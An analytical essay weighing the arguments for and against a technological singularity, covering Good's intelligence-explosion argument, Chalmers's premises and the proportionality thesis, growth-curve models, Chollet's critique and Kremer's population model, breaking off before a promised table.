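# Should a technological singularity be taken seriously? The arguments for and against, whatever the route to superintelligence

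## What a technological singularity is supposed to be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical rapid transition from a world in which humans are the most capable minds to one that contains far more capable minds. It differs from ordinary technical progress because it involves a feedback loop in which better minds build still better minds, and do so more quickly. Most people who discuss the idea have artificial intelligence in mind, but some have proposed that genetically enhanced humans or brains wired to computers could start the loop. Researchers disagree about whether a singularity will happen, partly because people use the word for several different ideas.

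### Where the word comes from

The general idea is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. The word "singularity" appeared half a century later in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. He paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, which doesn't mention thinking machines.

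In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that it could design even better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good opens the article by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he adds the proviso that it be docile enough to explain how to control it.

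Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, popularized the name "singularity" for this idea. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which compares the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. It also reproduces a later interview in which he dates his first use of the term to a panel in 1982. In physics, according to a line by Stephen Hawking that the Long Now Foundation quotes, the laws of science and the ability to predict would break down at the singularity inside a black hole. Most later writers cite Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* (1993), which he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who he thought had only normal progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence",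 and without it the world would just get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that each technology eventually levels off but a successor takes over, so overall progress remains exponential. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns" and predicts that it will lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s.

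In 2026 several people who run AI companies began to speak of the singularity as something already happening. The best-known case is Sam Altman's remark on a podcast in July that it had arrived, covered in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk posted much the same thing that month. They did not all mean the same thing by the word. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only "in the foothills of the singularity" in May, and that Altman's own 2025 essay had claimed no more than a "larval version" of AI improving itself. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, ties the claim to AI systems starting to work at the frontier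 of science. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already complained, fairly, that as far as he knew none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tries several definitions and concludes that none has been met.

### Three ideas under one name

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. In one of them, the singularity is the moment when progress starts to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what most people have in mind. His main groupings are those the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already distinguished. Yudkowsky (2007) describes three schools of thought and gives each a modest core claim and a bolder one.

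*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. It holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change comes faster now than it did 500 years ago, and anyone who expects the coming decades to bring only as much change as the past few will guess too low. Its bolder claim is that the pace of change is regular enough to predict when future advances will arrive, and neither claim requires a superhuman mind.

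Vinge's version of the singularity is the *event horizon*. He argues that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so the future will be different in kind once technology improves on human intelligence. A bolder claim is that the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's next move would require playing at its level. This seems too strong, because someone who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still safely predict that it will beat them.

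The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that significantly raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the stronger version of the idea, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises far past human level before physical limits stop it.

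Yudkowsky observes that the schools' core claims support one another, while their bold claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. This assumes that the post-human future is predictable, which contradicts the event horizon school. It also assumes that designers far cleverer than any human would improve chips at the old human pace, which contradicts the intelligence explosion school. So evidence for one school can be evidence against another, and a person who says "I believe in the singularity" has not said which school they mean.

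From here on, "technological singularity" means a rapid transition to superintelligence in which improvements speed up further improvement. The proposed mechanism is Good's intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds design still smarter minds, in repeated rounds. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term in nearly the same way. He treats the intelligence explosion as its core sense, between a loose sense (fast change with unpredictable results) and a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity).

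"Superintelligence" means a mind, or a group working as one, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers uses a stricter definition, a mind as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. There is no agreement on how fast "rapid" is. Chalmers allows decades for the step from greater-than-human machines to superintelligence, and mentions that some people expect it to take days.

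On this definition, a superintelligence that human engineers built over three centuries would not be a singularity. Machines that sped up their own improvement for a few rounds and then stalled a little above human level would not be one either. Whether superhuman minds are possible is therefore a separate question from whether a runaway would follow.

### Four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

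- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between person and computer becomes so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find means to improve natural human intellect.

Chalmers and Sandberg both discuss whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Vinge's list has no separate entry for it.

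Vinge grouped the network and interface projects together as "intelligence amplification". He thought they might well reach superhumanity more easily than AI, the obvious route, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. According to Fisher and Severini, he had gone further in the 1983 *Omni* column and called the technical process "not important".

He could say so because the loop needs minds that are better than existing ones at producing the next improvement in minds, whatever those minds are made of. Yudkowsky uses brain implants as his example of an intelligence explosion, saying that people with augmented intelligence would probably use it to design the next generation of implants. We can therefore ask whether runaway improvement is plausible before deciding what kind of mind would undergo it.

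Vinge also took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. This is partly right, because a critic who shows that one route is closed has not shown that they all are. But the routes are not fully independent. By Vinge's own account, the first three depend on better computer hardware, so if hardware improved less than expected, all three would suffer. The route also greatly affects speed, since a research team can release a new computer program within months, whereas a generation of enhanced children takes decades to grow up.

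### Three shapes of growth

People on both sides often argue about growth curves, mostly about three shapes. In each, A is the quantity that is growing and k is a constant, which differs between the three.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The rate of increase is proportional to the size already reached: dA/dt = kA.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is dA/dt = kA², where doubling A makes it grow four times as fast.

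A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling K. Its equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K). While A is small, the bracket is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. As A nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does the growth rate.

In this example, all three curves start at 100 and initially grow at 1 percent a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

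| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 20 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
| 50 | 165 | 200 | 162 |
| 90 | 246 | 1,000 | 232 |
| 99 | 269 | 10,000 | 250 |
| 300 | 2,009 | none | 757 |
| 500 | 14,841 | none | 966 |

An observer in year 10, with ordinary measurement error, could not tell which curve the data came from. The exponential doubles every 69 years. The hyperbola takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, at which point the formula is undefined. The exponential and logistic columns stay within 2 percent of each other for half a century, even though only the logistic has an upper limit.

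The same difficulty arises in a long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who holds that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the levelling off will take. Modis is right that many things that grow under competition run into limits, but knowing that a limit exists isn't enough to locate it. Fisher and Severini describe how in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected users to level off at around 72 percent of the population, a figure he offered as notional. In the United States the share is now around 92 percent and still rising.

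The hyperbola's vertical climb is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg notes that some people have dismissed the whole idea of a technological singularity as unphysical because they thought it required something to become infinite. Hardly anybody expects a literal infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the infinity as physicists often do, as a sign of where the model must stop matching reality. It suggests that a real process could follow a hyperbola closely for a while and then flatten, just as many exponentials turn out to be the start of an S-curve. If the flattening came only after capability had grown many thousandfold, the hyperbola would still have described the part that people care about.

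### What "taking it seriously" can mean

Someone who says that people should take a singularity seriously may be making any of three claims.

The boldest is *belief* that a singularity will happen. Fisher and Severini call this "strong transformationalism" and count Vinge as an early case, since he argued that competition between companies and governments would bring a singularity about even if everyone feared it. But he claimed only that it will happen if it can, and part of his 1993 essay imagines what people would see if it could not. In that case, he thought, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody would manage to automate the design work, and the result would look like a golden age and also be an end of progress. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

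A weaker claim is that the *probability* of a singularity is too large to ignore. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, yet he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. Some sceptics reject any such estimate. Fisher and Severini place the philosopher Margaret Boden among the strong sceptics, who doubt that anyone can make meaningful long-range predictions about technology.

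Another claim, *preparation*, is that getting ready for a singularity is worth the effort. Chalmers makes this claim too, saying that "even a small chance" of a singularity is reason to think about what forms it might take and how to influence the outcome.

A person can consistently support preparing for a singularity without believing that one will happen. On a simple expected-value calculation, preparation is worthwhile when the probability of a singularity, multiplied by the benefit preparation would bring if one came, exceeds the cost of preparing. Suppose a woman is 98 percent sure that no singularity will ever happen, but thinks that $1 billion of research and planning would avert $100 billion of harm if one did. The expected benefit is $2 billion, twice the cost, so she should support the spending. Homeowners reason the same way when they insure against a fire they don't expect.

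Some people in the public debate of 2026 held roughly this kind of mixed position. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the technology executive Robert Szczerba, who saw "no evidence" of a runaway beyond human control but still thought the pace of AI "deserves serious attention".

Conversely, someone who is certain that a singularity is coming, and that nothing people do beforehand will change how it goes, has a p of 1 and a b of zero, and should spend nothing. Vinge came close to this position. He thought people could neither prevent a singularity nor confine its products, but he stopped short of fatalism because he thought humans would still set the initial conditions.

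The case for preparation is weakest in its estimate of b. The woman's result depended mostly on setting b at a hundred billion dollars, and nobody has a good way of measuring such a number. With a large enough b, she could use the inequality to justify spending on any disaster she can describe, however unlikely. A sceptic can therefore accept the probability and still oppose preparation, by doubting that people who have never seen a superhuman mind could do anything useful about one in advance.

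## The argument that smarter minds would build still smarter ones

People who think a singularity is probable mostly rely on one short argument from Good. In an early version from 1959, included in Stafforini's collection of quotations, Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Chalmers starts from the 1965 version, which is tighter because Good defines the machine as better than any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines.

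Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on the date or on a particular design. He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles the later ones would use, since other machines would design them.

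Good's argument leaves out a step. A machine that outdoes every human designer can produce something better than the best human design, but it doesn't follow that it can produce something better than itself. Chalmers argues that it can, because humans designed the machine, so it can't be better than the best thing humans can design. If it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it builds, and to the one after that.

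The argument implies an endless series of machines, each smarter than its maker. It doesn't establish how much smarter each one would be, and a series can rise for ever while staying below a fixed limit. For example, the series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reaches 2.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to pick a premise to deny. He writes AI for a machine of at least human level, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence. His premises are:

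1. *Equivalence*: there will be AI, before long.
2. *Extension*: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification*: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, roughly. Chalmers chose these generous limits to make the premises easy to accept, but they still make the conclusion stronger than a claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and would eventually reach any level. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers pointed out that this rate gives 90 points in 300 years. That might produce a population at the level of AI+, but not a mind as far above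 the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. If he had included anything that prevents a singularity, his conclusion would be true by definition. Nuclear war, a worldwide ban and a general loss of interest are all defeaters. If clever machines turned out to be no good at designing cleverer ones, that would not be a defeater, because they would never have had the capacity.

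Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters concern motivation. Humans might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might conclude that creating successors is against their own interests. He discussed with cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might try to stop the research. They thought it would not, because stopping would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of the commentators, proposed another defeater. If superintelligent beings run many simulated worlds, he argued, then people are probably living in one, and its owners would destroy it before its inhabitants became a threat. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably leave most of their simulations running unobserved, as scientists do now.

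Chalmers lists resource shortages as defeaters, though he grants in a footnote that they could also count as a lack of capacity. Listing them as defeaters is a significant concession, because he also says that most feedback loops in nature stall when some resource, such as energy, runs short. Someone who expects progress to stall for want of electricity, chips or money can therefore accept all three premises and still deny that there will be a singularity. Chalmers answers that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of machines, and that the machines would find more.

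He supports the first premise by arguing that engineers could in principle emulate a brain, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making minds that people can easily improve to get more intelligent minds. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible, because parents can't get geniuses by doing it better. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning does seem to be extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. An opponent would have to claim that human intelligence happens to be the highest possible, or the highest that humans are able to make, and either would be quite a coincidence.

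For the third premise Chalmers uses mathematical induction, the method of proof in which each case delivers the next. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its maker AI₀, and let δ (delta) be the gap in intelligence between them. Then:

- AI₁ exists, by assumption.
- Whenever a system AIₙ exists, it can and (absent defeaters) will create AIₙ₊₁, which is more intelligent by at least δ.
- Enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence.

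The requirement that every step be at least δ rules out the series that approaches 2. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio, such as 10 percent, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

The ratio between two levels of intelligence depends on the scale used to measure them. Scores of 100, 110 and 121 rise by 10 percent each time. Their logarithms are 2, 2.041 and 2.083, which rise by about 2 percent and then by slightly less. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that match people's ordinary sense of how much smarter one mind is than another. This restriction is reasonable but vague, and IQ tests don't help because they only rank people against one another.

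### The proportionality thesis

The induction step is true only if a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and it is the most important assumption in the argument. In his example of how it might fail, a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In the table, both series start at 100.

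| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 116 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 |
| 5 | 161 | 121 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121 |

In the first series, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level at generation 49 and would keep growing without limit. In the second, every machine is smarter than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

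Even the first series is not necessarily fast. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, notes that a savings account paying 1 percent grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich. Forty-nine generations take about four years if each lasts a month, but over 1,200 years if each lasts 25 years, as with human children. Chalmers gets from "eventually" to "soon after" by adding the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains.

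Chalmers supports the thesis because he expects a 10 percent gain in ability to produce all sorts of breakthroughs, and so a gain of well over 10 percent in the next generation. As evidence, he argues that small differences in ability between people already have large effects. He says Alan Turing was not so far from an average person, yet Turing helped create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

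This example is weaker than it first appears. It shows that a little more ability can produce a much more valuable invention, but the thesis requires the invention to be a proportionately better designer. The example also compares Turing with average people, most of whom have never tried to design a computer. A fairer comparison would be between Turing and the next-best logicians of 1936, one of whom, Alonzo Church, reached an equivalent result in the same year by a different method.

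Chalmers also considers the worry that designers who improve a mind by small steps will get stuck, like a climber who always walks uphill and ends up on a minor summit. He replies that the number of possible designs is enormous, so there are many ways to improve, and that an intelligent designer can spot a promising design very different from the current one and leap to it. This is a good answer to the claim that progress must stop at a particular design, but a weaker answer to the claim that each leap takes more effort than the last.

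In the 2012 symposium, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the argument was unsound because a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ, which sets a minimum size for each step. That is correct but doesn't help much, because a critic can deny that the machines will keep managing steps of that size. Chalmers more or less agreed. He called the thesis "the key issue", said he had no knockdown argument for it, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. Thorstad later attacked the growth assumptions as scientifically implausible in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022).

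A schoolteacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley came up with a parody that tests the thesis well. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'".

Nobody expects a teaching explosion, although the parody has the same form as Good's argument. The obvious reason is that a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, partly because the pupils' brains have limits that no teacher can lift. AI may well differ in this respect, because an AI designer can change whatever sets the limit. But Good needed to establish that difference before writing that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

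### The speed explosion

Hanson had seen the same difficulty in the 1990s. On a mailing list about the future of technology, he suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take *longer* to improve themselves. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message of November 1996, that this wouldn't matter, because speed would be enough for a runaway, even without any gain in smartness.

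His reasoning starts from Moore's law, with computing power doubling every two years. Suppose that researchers need two years of *work* for each doubling, and that the researchers are themselves computer programs. The first doubling takes two years. The programs now run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The times add up as

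2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years,

and by then speed has, on paper, passed every finite level.

In his reply, Hanson (1996) made the obvious objection that "Computer power does not equal smartness." Vinge had already illustrated the point by asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". He called fast human-level thought "weak superhumanity" and thought that real superintelligence would require something more.

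Chalmers separates the two ideas for the same reason. In an intelligence explosion each generation of minds is more intelligent than the last, while in a speed explosion each is faster, and in principle either could happen without the other. But he thinks the dog example understates what speed can do for a mind that is already as good as a person's. In his reply he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Although a human could have any single one of its thoughts, he says the being would be about as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

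The two explosions would be most dramatic together. If each generation takes two years of subjective work and is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years. The pace becomes absurd by the 27th generation, which would have to arrive less than a second after the 26th, even though intelligence would have risen only about thirteenfold by then. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the process at some point, but he claims that those limits are probably far above the capacities of the human brain.

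Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked out a more careful version a decade before Yudkowsky. Ray Solomonoff was one of the founders of AI research, and he was thinking about money as well as time. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines of equivalent ability, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. He wrote two equations:

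- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The community grows faster when people spend more or when a dollar buys more.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. Computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community that works on it.

He set the constant *A* so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the pace he saw around him. Combining the equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

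The *c*² makes this a form of hyperbolic growth, so *c* becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive spending. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, that date is about 11 years away. Spending ten times as much shortens the wait to between four and five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to about 21. Most of the growth comes at the end. In the 11-year case, the community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold, then about one more year to grow tenfold again.

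Solomonoff took the infinity only as a sign that the equations had stopped being valid. He thought hundredfold growth within the 11 years was very likely. He said his weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate. That had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith that more would be invented.

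Both versions also assume that research consists of thinking. Building a chip factory takes calendar time, however fast its designers think. Suppose each doubling in Yudkowsky's example takes two subjective years of thought plus six months of construction that nobody can hurry. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, approaching six months. Computing speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still grows exponentially, eventually by a factor of about a thousand every five years.

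Yudkowsky later dropped the argument. Chalmers notes that the 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky set it out and forecast a singularity by 2021 is now labelled "obsolete".

### Is there such a thing as intelligence?

The argument so far treats intelligence as a quantity that a machine can have more or less of, and many critics think this is where it goes wrong. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay in *WIRED*, Kelly (2017) calls superhuman AI a myth. In the 2012 symposium, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Others thought the argument leaves out something essential to human intelligence: understanding (Susan Greenfield), having a body (Francis Heylighen) or culture (Chris Nunn).

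The best-known statement of this view is a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In his own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that intelligence is situational, so a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits what people can do, and that most human intelligence lies outside the skull, in civilization. Chollet expects intelligence to keep increasing as civilization and AI advance but, according to Mind Matters (2018), only at a linear pace.

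*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using technology. If people today can do more than their ancestors mainly because they have better tools and institutions, a better brain may add less than Good supposed.

Chalmers had prepared for objections of this kind by restating the argument with only two capacities, G and H, in place of "intelligence". G is *self-amplifying*, which means an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is something people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If humans can create a system with more G than they have, then, absent defeaters, both G and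 H will explode.

Suppose humans score 100 on G, which need not be a measure of intelligence, and the best system they can create scores 110. Self-amplification means that a system with 10 percent more G than humans can create systems with at least 10 percent more G than any that humans can create. So the 110 system can create one that scores at least 121, which can create one that scores at least 133, and so on.

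The restatement answers several critics well. Chalmers can reply to Dennett that a measure centred on humans at least captures something humans care about, and that an explosion in it would be important whatever it was called. He invites the other critics to adapt the argument to their own views. It still works if G is understanding, or if the AI has a robot body and a society of other minds to live among.

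It also exposes another way the argument could fail. Programming ability might explode while the ability to make peace, or to be happy, stays where it was. Chalmers regards this as an open question. He adds that G doesn't have to track H directly. It is enough if better designers are better at *creating* systems with H, since an engineer need not be happy to design a happy machine.

But the restatement adds no support for the doubtful assumption, the proportionality thesis. It makes the thesis part of the definition of G, and whether any real capacity fits that definition is as uncertain as before.

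Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He set out only to test whether Chollet's arguments were valid, and said he was not trying to prove that an explosion would happen.

Chollet had claimed that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that in the vast majority of possible problems the future has nothing to do with the past, and that nobody lives in a world like that. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is five in six after four heads and no tails.

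A rule that always answers 73 percent is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time and bad for most others. The rule above does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. A person does better still, because she would notice if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, a pattern the rule cannot detect. So some minds are more general than others in the actual world, even if none is general in every conceivable world. Chollet had written that humans are specialized in being human, just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses, and Yudkowsky replied that humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon.

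This seems right, and it refutes the claim that "more intelligent" has no meaning. Chollet also pointed out that existing AI systems were highly specialized, in tasks such as playing Go or labelling pictures. That was fair in 2017, but it doesn't describe later language models.

Chollet's point about surroundings is stronger. He observed that children who grow up without human company never develop ordinary human intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that culture was always present, so natural selection never favored brains that could manage without it, but an engineer might still be able to build such a mind. People build steel skyscrapers, though natural selection has never produced an animal with steel bones. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without the teachers and centuries of recorded games that human players rely on. It played against itself for three days and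 reached a level far above any human.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without the knowledge a civilization has accumulated. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the program had a perfect copy of its environment. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a computer can play out a game and learn who won in moments. A machine trying to discover a new drug would have to wait for cells to grow. Chollet's claim that the environment is the bottleneck therefore still holds for any subject where answers come from slow experiments. Good's argument depends on whether designing better minds is more like Go or more like drug discovery, which neither he nor Chollet settled.

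### Does it help that there are many routes?

Vinge drew confidence from the variety of routes to a greater-than-human mind. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that within some period AI has a 40 percent chance of producing such a mind, brain implants have a 15 percent chance and genetic enhancement has a 10 percent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 46 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 54 percent, compared with 40 percent for AI alone.

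The routes aren't independent, though, because AI and implants both need better computer hardware. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that hardware improves enough, and that neither can succeed otherwise. For AI and implants to keep their overall chances of 40 and 15 percent, their chances must be 80 and 30 percent if the hardware does improve. The chance that at least one of them works is then 43 percent, and adding genetic enhancement brings the total to 49 percent instead of 54. If all three routes depended on one shared condition, the total would be lower still, but it could never fall below 40 percent, the chance of the best single route.

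So the many-routes argument still holds with a good deal of dependence between the routes, as long as it is about *making* a superhuman mind. A singularity also requires a runaway, and there the number of routes helps much less. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the proportionality thesis is true of minds whatever they are made of, and that no route leads to a runaway without it. The chance of a singularity is then at most 0.49 × 0.30, or about 15 percent. More routes would raise the chance of making a superhuman mind, but even if that reached 100 percent, the chance of a singularity could not exceed 30 percent.

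The thesis might instead hold for some routes and fail for others. Chalmers needs it only for one class of systems that humans can get started on. Enhanced brains might run into limits that come from being made of cells, in which case genetic enhancement would stall while software would not. However, if each improvement to a mind is harder to find than the last, every route would face that problem. Chalmers also suspects that enhancing biological brains would be at best the first stage of an explosion, and that the enhanced people would eventually design entirely nonbiological minds. They would then face the same diminishing returns as other AI researchers.

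## The argument from the long history of accelerating growth

Another argument for a singularity is that economic growth has sped up enormously in the past, so it may do so again. This argument does not depend on the proportionality thesis. In a 2020 study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman notes that the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken millennia.

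This argument doesn't depend on a theory of how minds are made, but its conclusion is weaker, because an economy could in principle grow explosively without producing a superintelligence.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The most sweeping version of this argument is Kurzweil's law, the idea that new technologies take over as old ones level off. Fisher and Severini explain that he modeled it on Moore's law and expects each new technology's S-curve to be steeper than the one before.

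His best data concern computers. In a 2001 essay he tracked how much computing speed a fixed sum of money bought through five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. By his figures, that speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. This is good evidence that a new technology can take over when an old one levels off, but not that everything else speeds up too. Computing became billions of times cheaper over the twentieth century, while the world economy rarely grew by more than about 5 percent a year.

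Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Counting each decade at its final rate gives roughly that figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800, though neither total means much without a unit of progress.

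To get around this, Kurzweil plotted lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and found that the intervals between them shrink steadily. But somebody has to choose the milestones, and people know recent history in more detail than ancient history. Suppose a chronicler lists events that happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and so on years before her own time. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so her list shows regular acceleration towards the present. A chronicler in 1500 with the same habit would have found a singularity approaching in 1500. Kurzweil answers that lists by many different compilers show the same trend, but those compilers all live in the present, so they share the same bias.

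Modis, who had collected much of this material himself, condensed the lists into 28 milestones. He found that an S-curve fitted them better than an exponential, with the rate of change peaking at about the present, so he expects change to slow down. But because his curve starts at the Big Bang, it also implies that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, which he accepted. Data that can lead to that conclusion are probably too weak to show which curve is right.

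### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered a mechanism for the acceleration, and it involves only ordinary human minds. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from three assumptions:

- *Technology and people produce output on a fixed amount of land.* Output is *Ap*ᵅ, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, each extra person adds less output than the last.
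- *Technology limits population.* When people have more than they need to get by, their numbers grow until income per person falls back to its old level. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer ones.
- *People produce technology.* Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs no more to make if a million people use it. Technology therefore grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* is research productivity per person.

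On the second assumption, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, for example, 1 percent better technology supports about 3 percent more people. Putting the assumptions together gives

population growth rate = *gp*/(1 − α).

A population twice as large grows twice as fast, which is hyperbolic growth.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population since one million BC. In his main fit, each additional billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to annual population growth. For each date, the table compares the growth rate from this fit with the rate in his data over the period that follows.

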